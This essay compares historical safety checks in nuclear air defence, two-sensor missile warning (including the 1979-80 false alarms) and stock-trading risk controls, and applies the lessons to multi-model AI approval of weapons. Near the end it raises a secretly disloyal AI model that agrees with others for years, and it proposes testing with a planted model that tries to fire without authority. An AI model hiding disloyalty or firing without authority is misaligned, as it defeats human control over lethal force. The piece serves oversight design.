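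No American crew ever fired a nuclear air-defence weapon at an enemy, and the United States retired the last of them in 1986. Bright thinks they may have been among the most dangerous nuclear weapons of the period, because they were widespread and commanders had advance authority to use them. The lack of an accidental firing is only weak evidence that the arrangement was safe, because no bomber raid ever tested it.

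### Two kinds of sensor before a nuclear response

US missile warning relies on two physically different kinds of evidence. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars later track the missile. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater call this a "fundamental and critical design feature" because each system can check ambiguous data from the other.

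According to the senators, the radars should detect a submarine-launched missile within minutes of launch and an intercontinental missile several minutes after that. The northern radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes, so waiting for radar confirmation could take up to half the flight. The radars for detecting submarine launches gave only 3 to 7 minutes' warning.

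The armed forces saved time by taking some reversible steps before they had confirmed an attack. Bomber crews could start their engines on the first report and shut them down again. A nuclear response, which nobody could undo, required several rounds of assessment. Duty officers first held a conference to examine the data. If the threat looked possible, they brought senior commanders into a second conference, and if it persisted, a third would have included the president.

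From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 of these first conferences about possible threats to North America, or about two a week. They held another 3,703 for routine matters. Only four incidents, described in the table, led to the second kind of conference, and the third kind had never taken place.

| Date | What caused the alarm | What showed there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile | Not reported |
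| 9 November 1979 | Somebody accidentally fed simulated attack data into the live computer | Satellites had detected no launches |
| March 1980 | Soviet forces launched four real missiles in training, and one appeared to threaten North America | The projected impact points were in the Soviet Union |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty circuit put false numbers into warning messages | Displays fed directly by the sensors were empty |

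The November alarm simulated a mass Soviet attack. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* reported that ten interceptors took off and crews at about 1,000 missile silos went on alert. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports that NORAD recognised the error in three minutes. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) explains that officials checked the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. They did not need to wait for missiles to reach the radars, because a real mass attack would already have been visible from space.

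The missiles in the March alarm were real, so satellites and radar could have agreed that they had been launched. The uncertainty was about where one of them would land, which a second sensor could not settle. According to a memo held by the National Security Archive, the conference ended after five minutes, when officers found that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Several AI models could similarly agree that an object is a missile without determining whether it threatens anybody.

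### A faulty chip

At 2.26 am on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, but it soon showed intercontinental missiles, and a display at the Pentagon also showed an attack.

A faulty integrated circuit in NORAD's communications equipment was replacing some of the zeros in its messages with 2s. Officers at the command posts became suspicious because the numbers followed no sensible pattern and different posts saw different attacks. They could also look at displays that bypassed the faulty equipment. These were fed directly by the satellites and the submarine-watching radars, and they showed no missiles.

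A faulty vote-counting program could likewise turn three AI models' refusals into approvals, unless each model sent its signed verdict directly to the firing circuit.

Procedures can also keep a response going after the threat has been ruled out. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because its take-off was already part of the sequence. The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The same component had caused a six-second false alert on 28 May and caused another on 6 June. Engineers had changed the software after the 3 June alarm to catch a repeat, but the change did not immediately identify the next one. Officers still kept the response to a lower-level conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

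Strategic Air Command then added a check, even though its bombers might have only minutes to escape. Its duty officer had previously alerted the crews on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting them. NORAD also changed its routine test messages, which had used the same format as a real attack warning with the missile counts set to zero. The congressional audit office, GAO, concluded that these changes should prevent such false alerts.

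Hart and Goldwater were less sure that the controllers could have responded properly if false data had arrived just before genuine warnings. An enemy could make the sensors disagree, then attack while officers were looking for the fault. The same tactic would work against a weapon that stops to investigate whenever its models disagree.

### Whether two sensors are still fast enough

The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* describes a US Strategic Command instruction for using both kinds of evidence to set the threat level after satellites detect a possible missile. The practice therefore continued after the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Public sources don't establish whether the military has since made exceptions for faster weapons.

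Speed matters less here than height. Ignoring the height of the radar, the horizon formula used earlier gives a range of about 4,100 kilometres for a warhead 1,000 kilometres up. At 7 kilometres a second, the warhead arrives nearly 10 minutes after the radar could first detect it. A hypersonic glider 40 kilometres up would stay hidden until about 820 kilometres away. At 5 kilometres a second, it would arrive less than 3 minutes later, even though it is slower. (These figures are rough, because air bends radar waves less at great heights.)

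Satellites could still detect the glider's rocket at launch, but radar could confirm the warning only in the last few minutes. A second infrared satellite could confirm it sooner, and the Nautilus Institute notes that Strategic Command already relies on overlapping satellite views. But two infrared satellites might both mistake the same natural heat source for a launch. Hart and Goldwater reported such sources in the atmosphere and on the ground. Replacing the radar with another satellite would therefore save minutes but lose some of the independence that makes the check useful.

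### Stock orders without a check

Brokers send their customers' orders to stock exchanges under their own identification codes. By the late 2000s, some brokers let fast trading firms use those codes to send orders directly to an exchange. Traders called this "naked" access if nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The broker remained legally responsible for every trade (*A Return to Modesty*, a 2010 memo by the law firm WilmerHale).

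The skipped checks were simple. A computer compared each order with limits on price, size or the customer's total credit and rejected mistakes such as an order for a million shares instead of a thousand. Without them, a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 100 shares at $20, would commit the broker to $2 million of trades every second, or $20 million if the broker took 10 seconds to notice.

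Fast traders skipped the checks because reaching the exchange slightly earlier could get them a better price. The checks probably added between a few microseconds and a few milliseconds, although public figures from the time are poor. The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that unchecked orders made up 38 per cent of US share trading. If that was even roughly right, a large part of the market had lost a safeguard without any authority deciding to abolish it, because each broker worried that its customers would move to a faster one.

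The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, proposed a rule in January 2010, before the flash crash in May. The crash probably made the rule harder to oppose. All five commissioners voted for it on 3 November, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access*. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), known as Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that limit their financial exposure. *Market Access*, a page from FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, says the controls must work before a trade, which in effect bans naked access. The rule also covers the brokers' own trading, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule*.

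Most of the rule took effect in July 2011. *Not Much Ado About …*, a post on the trade blog A-Team Insight, reported less fuss than expected and concluded that most firms had found some way to comply, although it questioned what compliance meant. Markets Media, another trade publication, reported that specialised chips could perform the required checks in nanoseconds, with almost no effect on trading speed. Firms that sell such equipment benefit from that claim, but nanoseconds are plausible for checks that only compare a few numbers. A check that takes 100 nanoseconds adds about as much delay as 20 metres of fibre-optic cable.

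The rule probably encouraged this engineering. Traders had little reason to pay for a faster check while they could skip it, but a faster one became an advantage worth paying for once every broker had to perform it. The rule serves as the mutual promise needed in the racing model, and a regulator enforces it.

Some checks were still inadequate. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission later fined Knight $12 million for breaking its rule requiring such checks. The rule did not ensure that the checks worked, but a regulator outside the firm could examine the failure and punish it.

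### Why one check disappeared and two survived

| | President's permission for nuclear air defence | Two kinds of sensor | Checks on stock orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside authority enforced it | No, the president waived his own check | No, it was mainly the military's own procedure, though Congress reviewed it | Yes, the market regulator |
| Errors were visible and costly | No, nobody used the weapons in war | Yes, false alarms became public, and acting on one could have started a nuclear war | Yes, in money |
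| It could be made much faster | Hardly, because it needed one particular person | Partly, but radar has to wait until the missile is in view | Yes |
| Result | Removed before the weapons entered service | Kept, with more cross-checking after 1980 | Restored for every broker |

Lack of time alone doesn't explain these results. The check on bombers disappeared even though a raid might have given two hours' warning, while the check on missiles survived even though an attack gave only about 30 minutes. Outside enforcement doesn't fully explain the results either, because the two-sensor check survived without a regulator.

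The two surviving checks both involved visible errors. Officers dealt with a possible missile threat about twice a week, so they often saw what the two-sensor check was for. The limits on Patriot after it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 fit this pattern. But three cases and one extra example are too few to prove that visible errors help a check survive, and the two-sensor check may have survived mainly because a mistaken nuclear attack is much worse than a mistaken shot at a bomber.

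Getting AI models to agree can be faster than getting the president's permission, because models can answer in seconds or less. The bomber in the example flies 150 kilometres during a ten-minute telephone search, but only 250 metres during a 1-second vote. The Killian panel's argument would therefore be much weaker against such a vote. It would still apply to a supersonic missile close to a ship, where a delay of a few seconds can prevent a second shot.

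In missile warning, officers defending the radar could give a physical reason why it would catch errors that the satellites missed. If a second model reads the same radar track as the first, its supporters could cite only measurements, and commanders might drop a 5-second vote that had never prevented a mistake.

The stock-market check can run in nanoseconds because it only compares numbers, as a limit on price or size does, and doesn't have to judge what an object is. A small program that compares a target's position with a list of protected places could be nearly as fast, but a model examining a camera image could not. A mistaken refusal also does less harm in a market, where a trader usually loses some profit, than on a ship under attack. And a regulator can impose the same delay on every trader, but not on an incoming missile.

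Armed forces could better judge a second model's value by recording every disagreement and finding out afterwards which model was right. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by its own equipment, and its spokesmen could only estimate that there were two or three a year. Records of disagreements would reveal ordinary mistakes, but a secretly disloyal model might agree with the others for years. An inspector could test the protection against misuse by planting a model that tries to fire without authority during an exercise and checking whether the others stop it.
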